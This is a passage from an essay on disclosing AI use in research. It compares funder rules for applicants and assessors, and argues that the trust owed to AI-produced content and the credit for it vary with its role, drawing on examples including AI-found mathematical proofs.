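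So NIH has some reason to associate AI text with less original ideas, though the finding is a correlation, and investigators may use AI more for their safer projects. Reviewers also do not seem to have minded AI use. Among NIH proposals from two universities with requested start years from 2023 to 2025, those with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded. Given those dates, nearly all of the proposals must predate the rule.

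Other funders leave responsibility for AI-assisted ideas with the applicant. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across the EU, notes that researchers regularly seek input from AI or from other people, including to generate ideas, and holds the author fully and solely responsible either way (ERC, 2023, updated March 2026). The position states no duty to declare AI use. The Australian Research Council (ARC) accepts AI for "testing ideas". Its policy, in effect since 28 April 2026, asks applicants to take care that AI does not compromise their own intellectual contribution, and to be transparent about AI use when ARC asks (ARC, 2026). The reading team could send its hypothesis to the ERC without mentioning AI, but NIH might reject the application over the same sentence.

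### Applicants may, assessors mostly may not

Funders are much stricter with the experts who assess applications. The table covers eight funders or groups of funders, including four Canadian agencies (CIHR, NSERC, SSHRC and CFI) that issued joint rules in *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence*. The other rules not yet mentioned are in NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), the Australian National Health and Medical Research Council's (NHMRC's) *Revised policy on use of generative artificial intelligence in grant applications* (2026) and the Swiss National Science Foundation's (SNSF's) *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews*.

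| Funder | What assessors may use AI for | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | No part of analysing applications or writing critiques | Confidentiality |
| CIHR, NSERC, SSHRC and CFI | No part of the review, even with tools their institution provides | Confidentiality |
| Wellcome | Side tasks, such as checking for earlier research or refining language | Confidentiality |
| UKRI | Refining the language of a review | Confidentiality and judgement |
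| ARC | Grammar, spelling, formatting and readability | Confidentiality and judgement |
| NHMRC | Wording of review comments | Confidentiality and judgement |
| ERC | Language, translation, and searches on the proposal's topic | Confidentiality and judgement |
| SNSF | Polishing text and searching literature, after forming an opinion | Confidentiality and judgement |

Confidentiality matters more for assessors than for applicants, because applicants who paste a draft into a chatbot mostly risk their own ideas, while assessors who do so expose someone else's. The epistemic role of the content makes no difference to this concern, as with journal reviewers. The ERC, for instance, forbids assessors to paste even a proposal's bibliography into an external search tool.

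Better tools can resolve this worry about confidentiality. NIH argued in 2023 that AI tools offer no guarantee of where data will end up, but that argument is weaker if a model runs on the assessor's own computer. The Canadian agencies cite the danger of unauthorised disclosure, which explains their ban on public chatbots better than their ban on tools that a university has bought and secured.

The concern about reviewers' judgement applies even when the tool is secure. The ERC forbids reviewers from saving time by having a model summarise a proposal, even if the model runs locally and no data leave the machine, because understanding the proposal is a core part of their task. Reviewers may have a secure local tool expand their bullet points into paragraphs, as long as it adds no judgements of its own, though the ERC would rather have the bullet points. They may not have AI write a first draft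 for them to edit, or ask it whether their review has missed anything important.

That last prohibition is open to dispute. If a chatbot prompted a reviewer to look again at a possible flaw they had overlooked in the sampling plan, the panel would get a better assessment, and the reviewer would still decide whether the flaw was real. The ERC answers that deciding what matters in a proposal is the judgement it asked the reviewer to make.

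In Australia the emphasis has moved from confidentiality towards judgement. In 2023 the ARC and NHMRC both barred assessors from using generative AI on applications, stressing that entering application material into these tools would breach confidentiality (ARC, 2023; NHMRC, 2023). Since April 2026 both have allowed assessors to use AI for help with wording. The ARC now tells assessors not to use AI in forming an opinion of an application's quality, asks them about their AI use, and removes an assessment from the process if it suspects inappropriate use.

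One reason to let applicants get ideas from AI while forbidding assessors to get opinions from it is that other people test an application. Assessors criticise it, and if it wins funding, the study tests the hypothesis. Nobody tests a rejection in that way, because the rejected study may never take place. UKRI also picks assessors for their expertise and their "unique perspectives", and it could get a chatbot's opinion without them.

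### When the funder uses AI

CRANE's June call let applicants use AI without declaring it and warned that CRANE "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". Reviewers would be responsible for their reviews, and a panel would make the final ranking. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) then reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before any human read them. CRANE promised to reassess every application after academics criticised the process, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

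CRANE had disclosed its AI use in advance, but it specified the stage at which it would use AI, not the role AI would play. "Initial assessment" could mean sorting proposals by topic to reach the right reviewers, or it could mean rejecting them. Only rejection is a judgement of merit, and applicants could not tell from the call which one CRANE intended. CRANE also promised that reviewers would be accountable, but this did little for applicants whose proposals never had a reviewer.

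The British funders' joint statement rules out using generative AI to make funding decisions but allows secure tools for processing applications. Wellcome gives the example of checking whether an application falls within a scheme's remit. That can take judgement too, and staff who act on a wrong answer could reject an eligible application. UKRI's *Improving the funding service* describes a planned trial that compares what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions actually made. The trial can measure how often AI agrees with past panels, but that alone won't show whether the panels chose well.

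### What a declaration is for if assessors ignore it

Wellcome collects applicants' AI-use declarations for monitoring and does not use them in assessment. UKRI says that declared AI use will not affect assessment, and tells assessors not to consider AI use or speculate about it. Disclosure in a paper helps readers decide what to check, but a declaration in a grant application does not serve that purpose for assessors.

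Disclosure can still help the funder. Wellcome investigates concerns about misuse, and a declaration gives investigators something to check against the facts. Declarations can also show how applicants' use of AI is changing, at a time when funders are already under strain, as Grove reports in *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. Wellcome, which says applicants "must" declare AI use, should get better figures on this than UKRI, which says they "could". Applicants also have less reason to conceal AI use if admitting it cannot lower their score.

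Keeping AI-use declarations from assessors makes sense when they are judging ideas, since they can weigh a hypothesis's novelty and importance without knowing who thought of it. It makes less sense when they are judging the applicants' competence. A careful plan for recruiting schools used to be evidence that the applicants knew how schools work. If AI wrote the plan, assessors may credit the team with knowledge it lacks, and UKRI's rule stops them from asking whether AI was used.

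Funders can also test competence in person. From October 2026, UKRI is making more use of in-person verification, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards. It already bars applicants from using generative AI during interviews. If the reading team had to explain face to face why some schools might drop out and how it would respond, the panel would learn whether the team understood its own plan, whoever had drafted it.

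## When the origin of content should change a reader's trust

Journals and funders tend to be stricter about AI-made data and analysis than about AI-polished prose, but most of them give little reason for the difference. The best reason is that readers can check only some parts of a paper for themselves. Someone reading the study of the reading programme can see whether a sentence is clear and whether one step of the argument follows from another. But they cannot hear what a teacher said in an interview, so they depend on whoever or whatever made the transcript.

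The argument has four steps.

1. Authors owe readers a disclosure when it should change what readers believe or what they check.
2. The origin of content should change those things only where readers must rely on its producer.
3. Readers must rely on the producer far more for some epistemic roles than for others.
4. So the duty to disclose should vary with the role.

The argument covers only trust. Authors may owe a disclosure for other reasons, such as giving credit, even when readers have no cause to doubt the content. The argument is also about how readers should respond, which may differ from how they do. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes an experiment in which lay people trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than to a PhD student, without being told how anyone had checked the output. The four steps should help to judge when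 such a reaction is reasonable.

### Taking someone's word

Philosophers call it testimony when people learn something from what others tell them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* asks why a hearer should accept a claim on the speaker's word alone, given that speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly.

In the influential paper *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that people can rationally believe something without having examined the evidence. Most people have never examined the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but their belief that it does is still rational if they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it. These reasons are odd because they are about the expert rather than about smoking, and the case against smoking gets no stronger when another layperson hears that experts have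 made it. Hardwig adds that the person relied on may also be relying on others, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how the team arrived at a given number in it.

Suppose a team studying children's reading reports that teachers often mentioned pupils reading more at home. Readers take the team's word for it, presumably assuming that someone on the team read the interviews. If AI coded the interviews and nobody read them, the finding rests on the AI's coding alone, and readers are mistaken about what supports it.

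Readers' usual reasons for trusting the authors don't help much here. Rolin's *Trust in Science* summarises a later paper in which Hardwig held that a trustworthy source is honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of its own knowledge. Researchers look for signs of these qualities in people. Miller and Freiman's survey of the field, *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, reports that they question collaborators about their work and take note of institutions and journals. All of that is evidence about the authors, but it gives readers little idea of how well a chatbot sorts interview passages.

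Some critics of Hardwig think that hearers normally have enough indirect evidence, such as an expert's record of true predictions, that they don't need to trust blindly. Miller replies that a report based on bad evidence can look just like one based on good evidence to the person who receives it. Readers of coded interviews face this problem because a table of themes looks the same whether the coder was careful or careless. Disclosing who or what did the coding at least lets readers know whose record to check.

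Whether a chatbot can give testimony at all is disputed. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists many philosophers who think chatbots make assertions, but also presents the objection that only something able to form beliefs and decide what to say, sincerely or not, can assert anything. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that the output of models carries traces of the human testimony in their training text but lacks the standing of testimony, because no speaker takes responsibility for it.

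The argument from reliance does not require deciding whether a model is honest. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes trusting a source, which means assuming that it has good reasons for what it says, from relying on it, which means assuming only that it can have them and is trying to. Baseball managers choose hitters by their averages and rely on the best ones, although even those miss more often than they hit. It is awkward to say that a model is "trying", but the part of Machery's account about competence still applies, so a reader can rely on a model with a good record at transcription.

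### Where a claim came from and what supports it

One objection is that judging a claim by its source is a fallacy, because a sound proof is sound even if a liar wrote it.

Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which people test and defend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes Karl Popper's view that how an idea occurs to someone is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". The terms are often associated with Hans Reichenbach, but Aufrecht (2010) argues that he was distinguishing scientists' actual thinking from the "cleaned-up" arguments they present in public.

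The reading team's hypothesis is safe on either version. It might have come from a chatbot, a head teacher or a dream, and the test scores would bear on it in the same way. (This assumes the hypothesis came first. If the chatbot proposed it after going through the scores, the same scores are a poor test of it, but that is equally true when a person does this.)

Data are different because readers have no justification to weigh except how the data were produced. If a file records that a pupil scored 41, the only reason to believe it is that the pupil sat a test, somebody marked it and somebody copied the mark into the file. If a model estimated the 41 because the pupil was away that day, the reader no longer has that reason to believe it.

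So judging a hypothesis or a proof by its origin can fairly be called a fallacy, but asking where a score came from cannot. Hardwig similarly argues that doubts about a speaker's honesty or motives are "not always fallacious", and that they matter more to a layperson listening to an expert than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself.

### What an imperfect check leaves behind

A stronger rival view accepts that readers rely on producers, but holds that checking a claim makes its origin irrelevant. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026) formalize this view in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*. They represent AI's share in producing a claim as a number from 0 to 1, and verification as a yes or no. Whatever AI's share, authors may present the claim as warranted only if people have verified it and at least one identifiable person takes responsibility for it.

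Stoyanov and Ilieva acknowledge that completed verification does not guarantee truth. Some errors get through, and the number depends on how many there were to begin with. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI codes 1,000 interview passages and gets 15% wrong, while people code another 1,000 and get 5% wrong. A check catches 60% of the errors in each set, and the team discards those passages. The AI-coded set then has 60 errors in 910 passages (about 6.6%), and the human-coded set has 20 in 970 (about 2.1%).

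| Share of errors the check catches | AI items still wrong | Human items still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 5% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

If a share *e* of items is wrong and a check removes a share *c* of the errors, the share of remaining items that are wrong is *e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*).

Unless the check is perfect, the AI items remain at least three times as likely to be wrong. Whether a reader should care depends on the gap in error rates, which falls from ten percentage points with no check to about half a point when the check catches 95% of errors. A reader who accepts a 1% error rate doesn't need to know an item's origin with the 95% check, but would want to know it if the check caught only 60%.

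The team would need a check that catches about 88% of the AI's errors to bring the AI items down to the human error rate of 2.1%. The same check therefore doesn't give the same assurance for both sets. It could also catch a smaller share of the AI's errors, because plausible mistakes are harder to spot. If it caught only 40% of them, 9.6% of the remaining AI items would be wrong.

Stoyanov and Ilieva can reply that verification should suit the claim, as they recommend. But if the amount of checking needed depends partly on the error rate of whoever did the work, then origin still matters, both to authors planning their checks and to readers judging whether those checks were enough. In any case, Stoyanov and Ilieva's condition governs what authors may present as warranted, and they still want authors to disclose material AI use so that others can assess the work.

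It also matters who checks the content, because a reader who checks an item no longer depends on its producer, while one who relies on the authors' check depends on the authors. Weaver and colleagues give sample disclosure statements that differ a good deal in how much they help a reader judge the authors' checking. One says only that the authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content. Another says that a named author re-ran every analysis with established scripts and compared the results with the raw data, which gives a reader some idea of how many errors the check would have missed.

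### From checkable content to content taken on trust

Checkability is how well a reader can use the published material to confirm that content is correct, without relying on whoever produced it. The table lists the six roles in rough order, starting with the one that requires the least reliance on the producer.

| Role | What readers can check for themselves | What they take on the producer's word |
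|---|---|---|
| Idea | A hypothesis against the results, and a method against its description | Almost nothing |
| Wording | Whether the text is clear and fits the results in the paper | That editing or translation kept the original meaning |
| Argument | Whether each step follows | Facts the argument brings in from elsewhere |
| Analysis | Everything, if the authors publish data and code; otherwise only whether the numbers look plausible | That the code did what the methods section describes |
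| Data | Whether the figures are consistent with each other | That the events happened as recorded |
| Judgement | The assessor's reasons, if the assessor gives any | That the assessor is competent |

The order is debatable in the upper half, and content can move up as it becomes easier to check. An argument becomes fully checkable when it is written as a computer-checked proof, and an analysis moves up once its authors release their data and code. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends linking every important claim directly to the experiment, data set or analysis that supports it, which would move many claims up. It also recommends documentation in proportion to the importance of the machine's contribution, and mentions the central hypothesis alongside the analysis. That standard may be right for assigning credit, but for trust, the analysis needs far more documentation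 than the hypothesis.

Much also depends on the reader's expertise. Rolin, drawing on the philosopher Susann Wagenknecht, calls dependence translucent when readers could have done the work themselves but left it to someone else, and opaque when they lack the expertise to do it. A statistician's dependence on the team's regression is translucent, while that of a head teacher deciding whether to buy the programme is opaque. Weaver and colleagues set their threshold by what a peer in the discipline would need to know, which suits the statistician. It also helps the head teacher, provided a statistician actually examines the work.

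The name of a task doesn't show how much of the author's judgement a model has taken over. Mirończuk gives the example of a model that gathers references. This is routine work if the author assesses every source independently and doesn't treat the list as complete, but the model takes over part of the judgement if the author relies on the list to determine which sources count. Readers can look up each reference in the paper, but they can't see the ones the model missed.

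Judgement comes last because readers accept it on the strength of the assessor's competence, so their grounds for accepting it depend partly on who the assessor was. A transcript that matches the recording is just as good whoever typed it. But if a teacher calls the programme's paperwork "a real joy", a coder has to decide whether to file that under enthusiasm or complaint, and readers who see only the totals are relying on the coder to recognise sarcasm.

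Asking the coder for reasons helps up to a point. If the reasons alone convince the reader, the content serves as an argument and the coder's competence no longer matters. Only the part that the reader accepts because of who made it still counts as judgement.

A check doesn't remove the reliance either, since a check on a judgement is another judgement. If a second coder rereads the passage and agrees, readers can rely on two people instead of one, which is better, but they still have to rely on someone's judgement. This is a good reason for the clause in the draft by Weaver and colleagues that covers expert decisions authors delegate to AI "even if a human researcher later validated or verified the result". The clause makes sense for coding, but it goes further than trust requires for decisions that somebody can fully confirm, such as whether two records belong to the same pupil.

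Some judgements also involve values. Rolin reports Torsten Wilholt's argument that scientists who accept a hypothesis have decided how much risk of error to tolerate, which depends on how harmful a mistake would be. To recommend the reading programme, the team has to weigh the harm of schools wasting money against the harm of pupils missing out on something that works. Readers may reasonably want to know that a person weighed those harms and will answer for the result.

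None of this rules out relying on AI for judgement. Where later events show who was right, a model can build up a record, and readers can use it much as Machery's managers use batting averages. They would still need to know that a model made the judgement in order to consult the right record. But many judgements are never tested this way. Unless someone asks the teacher, for example, no later event will show whether the teacher's remark belonged under "complaint".

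### Checks that nobody makes

The scale describes what readers could check, but they mostly don't check it. Hardwig observed that scientists do not repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and "something seems fishy about it". Rolin adds that repeating work is expensive, that scientific communities value novelty more than replication, and that peer review was never designed to audit every stage of a study. If nobody runs a team's published code, readers still rely on the team, even though they could check the code.

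This is a serious problem for the second step of the argument, which says that origin matters only where readers *must* rely on the producer. If a perfect check exists but readers apply it to only one item in ten, then under the same invented error rates, about 13.7% of the AI items left in the paper would be wrong, against 4.5% of the human ones. Those rates are close to what they would be with no check at all.

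Publishing code arguably makes it safer even if nobody reads it, because anyone with a doubt can check it. But readers need a reason to doubt, and disclosure can provide one. Suppose a reader has 2,000 coded passages, half coded by AI and half by people, and time to check 200. If the AI miscoded 15% of its passages and people miscoded 5% of theirs, checking 200 at random would find about 20 errors. If the reader knew which passages AI had coded and checked only those, they would find about 30.

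The second step therefore needs rewording. Origin should matter wherever readers will reasonably rely on the producer, whether because they can't check the content or because checking isn't worth their time. The duty to disclose is then weaker for content readers can check, but it still exists, and it grows with the content's importance to the conclusion. A mistake in the regression code could overturn the study's main result, so the team should say that AI wrote the code even if it publishes every line.

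Readers usually can't check the disclosure either. Participants in the design sessions behind *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which presents a form-based tool for writing disclosures, often described disclosure as an "honour" system. An admission of AI use is fairly believable, since authors have little to gain by inventing one, but a statement that they used no AI deserves more caution.

### Fluent prose as evidence

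Readers can check wording more easily than most other content, which suggests that authors can usually leave AI polishing out of a disclosure. But clear, well-organised prose used to be some evidence that a paper's authors had taken trouble and understood their subject. If AI supplied the clarity, readers may trust the data and the analysis more than they should.

However, fluency was never very good evidence. It favoured confident writers over careful ones and counted against researchers working in a second language, a group Mirończuk mentions as likely to benefit from AI help. It is also becoming weaker evidence every year. Once anyone can get fluent prose for free, readers should stop drawing conclusions from it in any paper, whether or not the authors disclose polishing. Disclosure by honest authors would not make the prose in other papers informative again.

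This reply is weaker when the content is an argument. The reading team's causal section might say that keener schools were more likely to join the programme, and that the regression adjusts for this. A reader would normally infer that someone on the team had thought about which schools joined and why. If AI wrote the section, perhaps nobody did. The reader can still check the logic on the page, but now has a reason to look for rival explanations that the section leaves out.

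Even a full disclosure doesn't show whether the team understands its own argument. Mirończuk calls the capacity to understand, justify and defend a claim "authorial warrant", and suggests that supervisors or examiners probe it by questioning people live, without a model to help them. UKRI's interviews for higher-risk awards could probe grant applicants' understanding in a similar way. Mirończuk acknowledges that nobody has yet tested how well such questioning works, and readers of a paper can't question the team.

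### When AI makes fewer mistakes

The analysis so far rests on the assumption that AI makes more errors than people do, but at some tasks it already makes fewer. Readers who learn that AI did such a task should trust the result more. For example, if AI coded 3% of passages wrongly and people 5%, the check that catches 60% of errors would leave 1.2% of the AI-coded passages wrong and 2.1% of the human-coded ones.

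The argument still holds, because none of its four steps depends on AI being worse. But it counts against any rule that covers only AI. If disclosure is required because readers rely on the work, a team that had one tired student transcribe all 60 interviews should disclose that too. Interview studies often report who did the transcription and coding, so this would not be a very unusual requirement.

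There is still some reason to single out AI for now. Readers know roughly how often a trained person mishears a recording, and much less about a given model's error rate, which can change with the next version. An average error rate can also hide a pattern. Several typists make different mistakes, many of which will cancel out in a large set of interviews, but a single model may make the same mistake every time. If it regularly transcribes "can't" as "can" in one region's accent, it could distort a comparison between schools more than typists who make more mistakes overall. To look for such a pattern, readers need to know which model and version the team used.

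## Which AI contributions matter for credit

A chatbot proposed the reading team's hypothesis. That gives readers no reason to doubt the results, but it may change what they think of the team. Credit is recognition for a contribution, and careers depend on it because employers and funders choose people partly by what they believe those people have contributed. Accountability means answering for the work, including investigating suspected errors and correcting them. Journals could combine the two as authorship because the person who does the work normally gets both, but an AI system can make a contribution that deserves recognition without being able to answer for it.

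### Why AI cannot be an author

The ICMJE sets four criteria for authorship. Authors must have contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data. They must also have drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it. The reading team's chatbot arguably meets the first two criteria, since it proposed the hypothesis, coded the interviews and drafted the causal argument, but it does not meet the last two, approval and accountability.

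Other bodies give similar reasons. The World Association of Medical Editors notes in *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* that a chatbot lacks the legal standing to sign a conflict-of-interest statement. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, adds in *Authorship and AI tools* that AI tools cannot manage copyright agreements. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires all listed authors of its 2027 papers to be human and responsible for the submission, according to *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity.

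These reasons would exclude an AI from authorship whether it designed the whole study or only corrected the punctuation, so they don't settle how much credit the human authors deserve. Disclosing AI use doesn't shift blame to the AI, because COPE holds authors fully responsible even for the parts an AI tool produced.

The ICMJE criteria can leave a paper with no author if they are applied strictly. If a chatbot devises and carries out a study, and a researcher reads the result critically, approves it and agrees to be accountable for it, the chatbot fails the last two criteria and the researcher arguably fails the first.

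### CRediT, a list of roles for people

A byline doesn't show who did what, so many journals also print a statement of contributions. The Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT, provides a shared list of 14 roles for these statements. The US standards organisation NISO approved it as a standard in 2022, according to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*. In one such statement, Hosseini and colleagues credit Bert Gordijn with investigation, validation, and review and editing, and Kristi Holmes with roles including funding acquisition and supervision.

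CRediT doesn't determine authorship, and its roles don't match what readers need to know to trust a paper. Raising money for a study is a role, though hardly any reader's belief in the findings depends on who raised it. Ideas have their own role, "conceptualization", but argument does not. In NISO's *CRediT role descriptors*, the role for writing the original draft includes substantive translation, so a person who worked out the reading team's causal argument and a person who translated the draft could appear under the same heading.

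None of the 14 CRediT roles is for AI. If a team member picked a hypothesis from a chatbot's suggestions, the team could credit that person with conceptualization, which covers the "formulation or evolution" of research goals. Readers would probably conclude that the person had thought of the hypothesis. GAIDeT, a separate taxonomy described in infoDOCKET's *GAIDeT* (2025), is for reporting the tasks that researchers delegate to AI. Readers would need both lists to see how the people and the AI divided the work.

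### The argument from credit

The credit argument for disclosure is that credit should follow intellectual contribution. Readers who see names on a paper and no mention of AI will assume that those people did the intellectual work. Authors should therefore disclose the intellectual work that AI did, because otherwise they get credit for it.

The argument applies only to contributions that readers would otherwise credit to the authors, so it doesn't require the reading team to disclose its machine-made transcripts.

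Ideas are the AI contribution that most clearly matters for credit. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, imagines a theorist disclosing that AI proofread the paper, shortened its proofs, answered the theorist's questions, or supplied both the questions and the answers. In the last two cases the theorist has read everything and takes responsibility for it, so a reader has much the same grounds for trusting either paper, but only in the first of these did the theorist come up with the questions.

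Tests designed around evidence can miss this difference. Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, would make disclosure mandatory only when AI use is intentional and substantial. They count a use as substantial if AI makes decisions that directly affect the results, or generates or analyses content, data or images. A researcher who asks a chatbot for ten hypotheses and tests one could reasonably wonder whether a one-line suggestion counts as "content".

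How much credit an idea deserves depends on how hard it was to think of. Most people would guess that a reading programme might raise reading scores, so the team gains little by passing off that hypothesis as its own. It would gain much more by claiming a surprising suggestion from the chatbot that turned out to be true, such as that the programme works mainly because pupils start reading to younger siblings.

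In mathematics, too, the idea can be harder than the proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a theorem that was easy to state exactly and easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express. If AI had done that part, disclosing only its help with the proof would leave out the main contribution.

### Proofs found by machines

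Several results from 2026 show how much credit and trust can differ. In October, Anthropic published *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, each involving three variables, can all be true at once. The paper refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

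According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens (the units of text a model writes) and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The hosting site, Hexagon, labels the paper as primarily AI-generated text, gives the extent of human understanding as "some parts", and lists Anthropic as the contributor.

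The result also has a formal version in Lean 4, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. Readers can therefore judge whether the theorem is true without the provenance statement, but they need the statement to assign credit. Without it, they would assume that Anthropic's researchers had devised the algorithm. Improving the presentation would not be enough to make anyone an author under the ICMJE criteria, though these don't bind computer scientists. Anthropic's staff can still claim credit for building the model.

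In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts in the subject.

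The human contribution was larger in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Alpöge relied heavily on Claude, but described steering the work into the right framework before Claude finished the proof. The institute offers $1 million for a solution, and its president, Martin Bridson, says it is still discussing who deserves the credit, according to *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

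Software has verified Anthropic's Riemann proof, but the Clay Institute says formal verification alone does not satisfy the prize rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

### Three objections

Unlike a person, a machine loses nothing when someone else takes credit for its work. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, refused the Clay prize partly because the institute had not also given it to Richard Hamilton, whose work Perelman considered important to the proof. Hamilton had a claim to recognition, but there is little reason to think Claude has one. Gasarch remarks that if the aim were really to attribute credit, conferences would accept AI systems as authors.

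The objection shows that authors don't owe disclosure to the machine, but they may still owe it to the people they would otherwise mislead. A student who hires a willing ghostwriter doesn't wrong the ghostwriter but still deceives the examiner. Other researchers may also have a claim, since Scientific American reports that language models often repeat human ideas without attribution. If the reading team's hypothesis came from somebody else's paper, naming the chatbot would not credit that person, but it would warn readers that the idea might have an earlier source. The authors would still have to look for that source, because the ICMJE makes people responsible for citing the sources of AI-generated content.

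Another objection, which Hosseini and colleagues raise about help with writing, is that common tools fall below the threshold for acknowledgment. They compare AI with the post office, which nobody thanks in print even when a project needs it to collect samples. The comparison works less well for ideas and proofs, because people think more highly of researchers for proving a theorem but not for having their parcels delivered.

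Still, the objection could become right with time. Gasarch expects that everyone will soon use AI for research at some level. Once readers assume by default that a model found the proof, leaving out AI use will no longer mislead them, and it will be people who worked without AI who have a reason to say so. A commenter on Gasarch's post has already suggested calling their work "handcrafted mathematics".

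The remaining objection is that credit has always gone to people who use instruments well. An astronomer gets credit for a discovery made with a telescope because choosing where to point it and interpreting the image take skill. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof fits this pattern quite well. The 3-SAT algorithm doesn't, if nobody guided the model. The Navier–Stokes result fits only in part, and its cost raises a further problem. Fortnow (2026) asks in *How Will We Judge?* whether the field is now rewarding good prompting and access to more expensive models.

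Even if skilled use of AI deserves credit, that is a poor reason not to disclose it. Astronomers report which telescope they used, and nobody can tell how much skill an instrument's user needed without knowing what the instrument did by itself.

### Comparing people

The best reply to all three objections is that hiring committees, prize juries and funders have to compare people. Suppose two candidates for a job have each published a good proof, and one spent a year finding it while the other got it from a model in an afternoon. A committee that treats the proofs as equal evidence of talent is making a mistake, even if the model has no interest in credit. In *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, Lemire (2026) claims that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good PhD thesis in mathematics in a few weeks. If so, a thesis is weaker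 evidence of its author's ability than it used to be. NIH refuses to fund applications that are not the applicants' original ideas because of a similar concern.

But disclosure may not help committees much. Fortnow warns that once committees use AI disclosures to judge people, authors will write them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Gasarch understands that disclosures to STOC will not affect acceptance, so authors have no reason to lie, but he wonders what reviewers are then supposed to do with the information. A committee that uses disclosures to assign credit will make them less reliable.

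A group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed another approach, which Fortnow recommends. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. They would also test the candidate's understanding of those works more thoroughly, for example in a talk at the blackboard. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European committees already ask applicants for three papers, and that the German and Dutch research funders also judge a track record on a few publications. Testing understanding is the larger change, and STOC is trying something similar by requiring a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining the work.

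These tests don't show who had the idea. A candidate who studied a model's proof for months could do better in the talk than one who found a proof alone and explains it badly. But the tests can show whether a candidate understands a proof or has only checked it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a graduate student, until every step seemed checked. When Michael Sipser, Fortnow's adviser, asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow couldn't give any.

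How much committees should value understanding over originality depends on what they want from the person they hire. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that human understanding was always the real product of mathematics and that theorems are only its residue. On that view, a committee can largely ignore who found a proof, which weakens the credit argument for disclosing AI's role in finding it. A department that wants someone to open up new areas has more reason to ask where the candidate's ideas came from. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges committees to say in their job advertisements which activities they value. This would also tell candidates which uses of AI they need to explain.

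### Trust and credit side by side

The table applies both tests to the reading study. The trust ratings depend on how much readers must rely on whoever produced the content. The credit test is whether not disclosing the AI use would lead people to credit the authors with something they did not do.

| Role | AI's contribution | Importance for trust | Importance for credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Proposed the hypothesis | Low | High if the idea is original, low if it is obvious |
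| Wording | Polished the prose | Low, unless the meaning changed | Usually low, but higher in fields that prize the writing itself |
| Argument | Wrote the causal case | Medium | High, because readers take it as the team's own reasoning |
| Analysis | Wrote the regression code | High, but lower if someone checks the published code | Low for a standard model, high for a new method |
| Data | Transcribed the interviews | High | Low, because transcription is routine |
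| Judgement | Decided what teachers meant | High | Medium to high, because it suggests expertise in the subject |

A brilliant hypothesis from a chatbot affects credit but not trust, while 60 machine-made transcripts affect trust but not credit. A disclosure rule designed around only one of these will miss contributions that matter for the other.

The two purposes also call for different details, even though one statement could list everything that passes either test. Readers judging the transcripts need to know the model's version and how the team checked its output. A hiring committee needs to know which team member did what, and "AI proposed the hypothesis" doesn't show whether the candidate refined the idea or merely accepted it.

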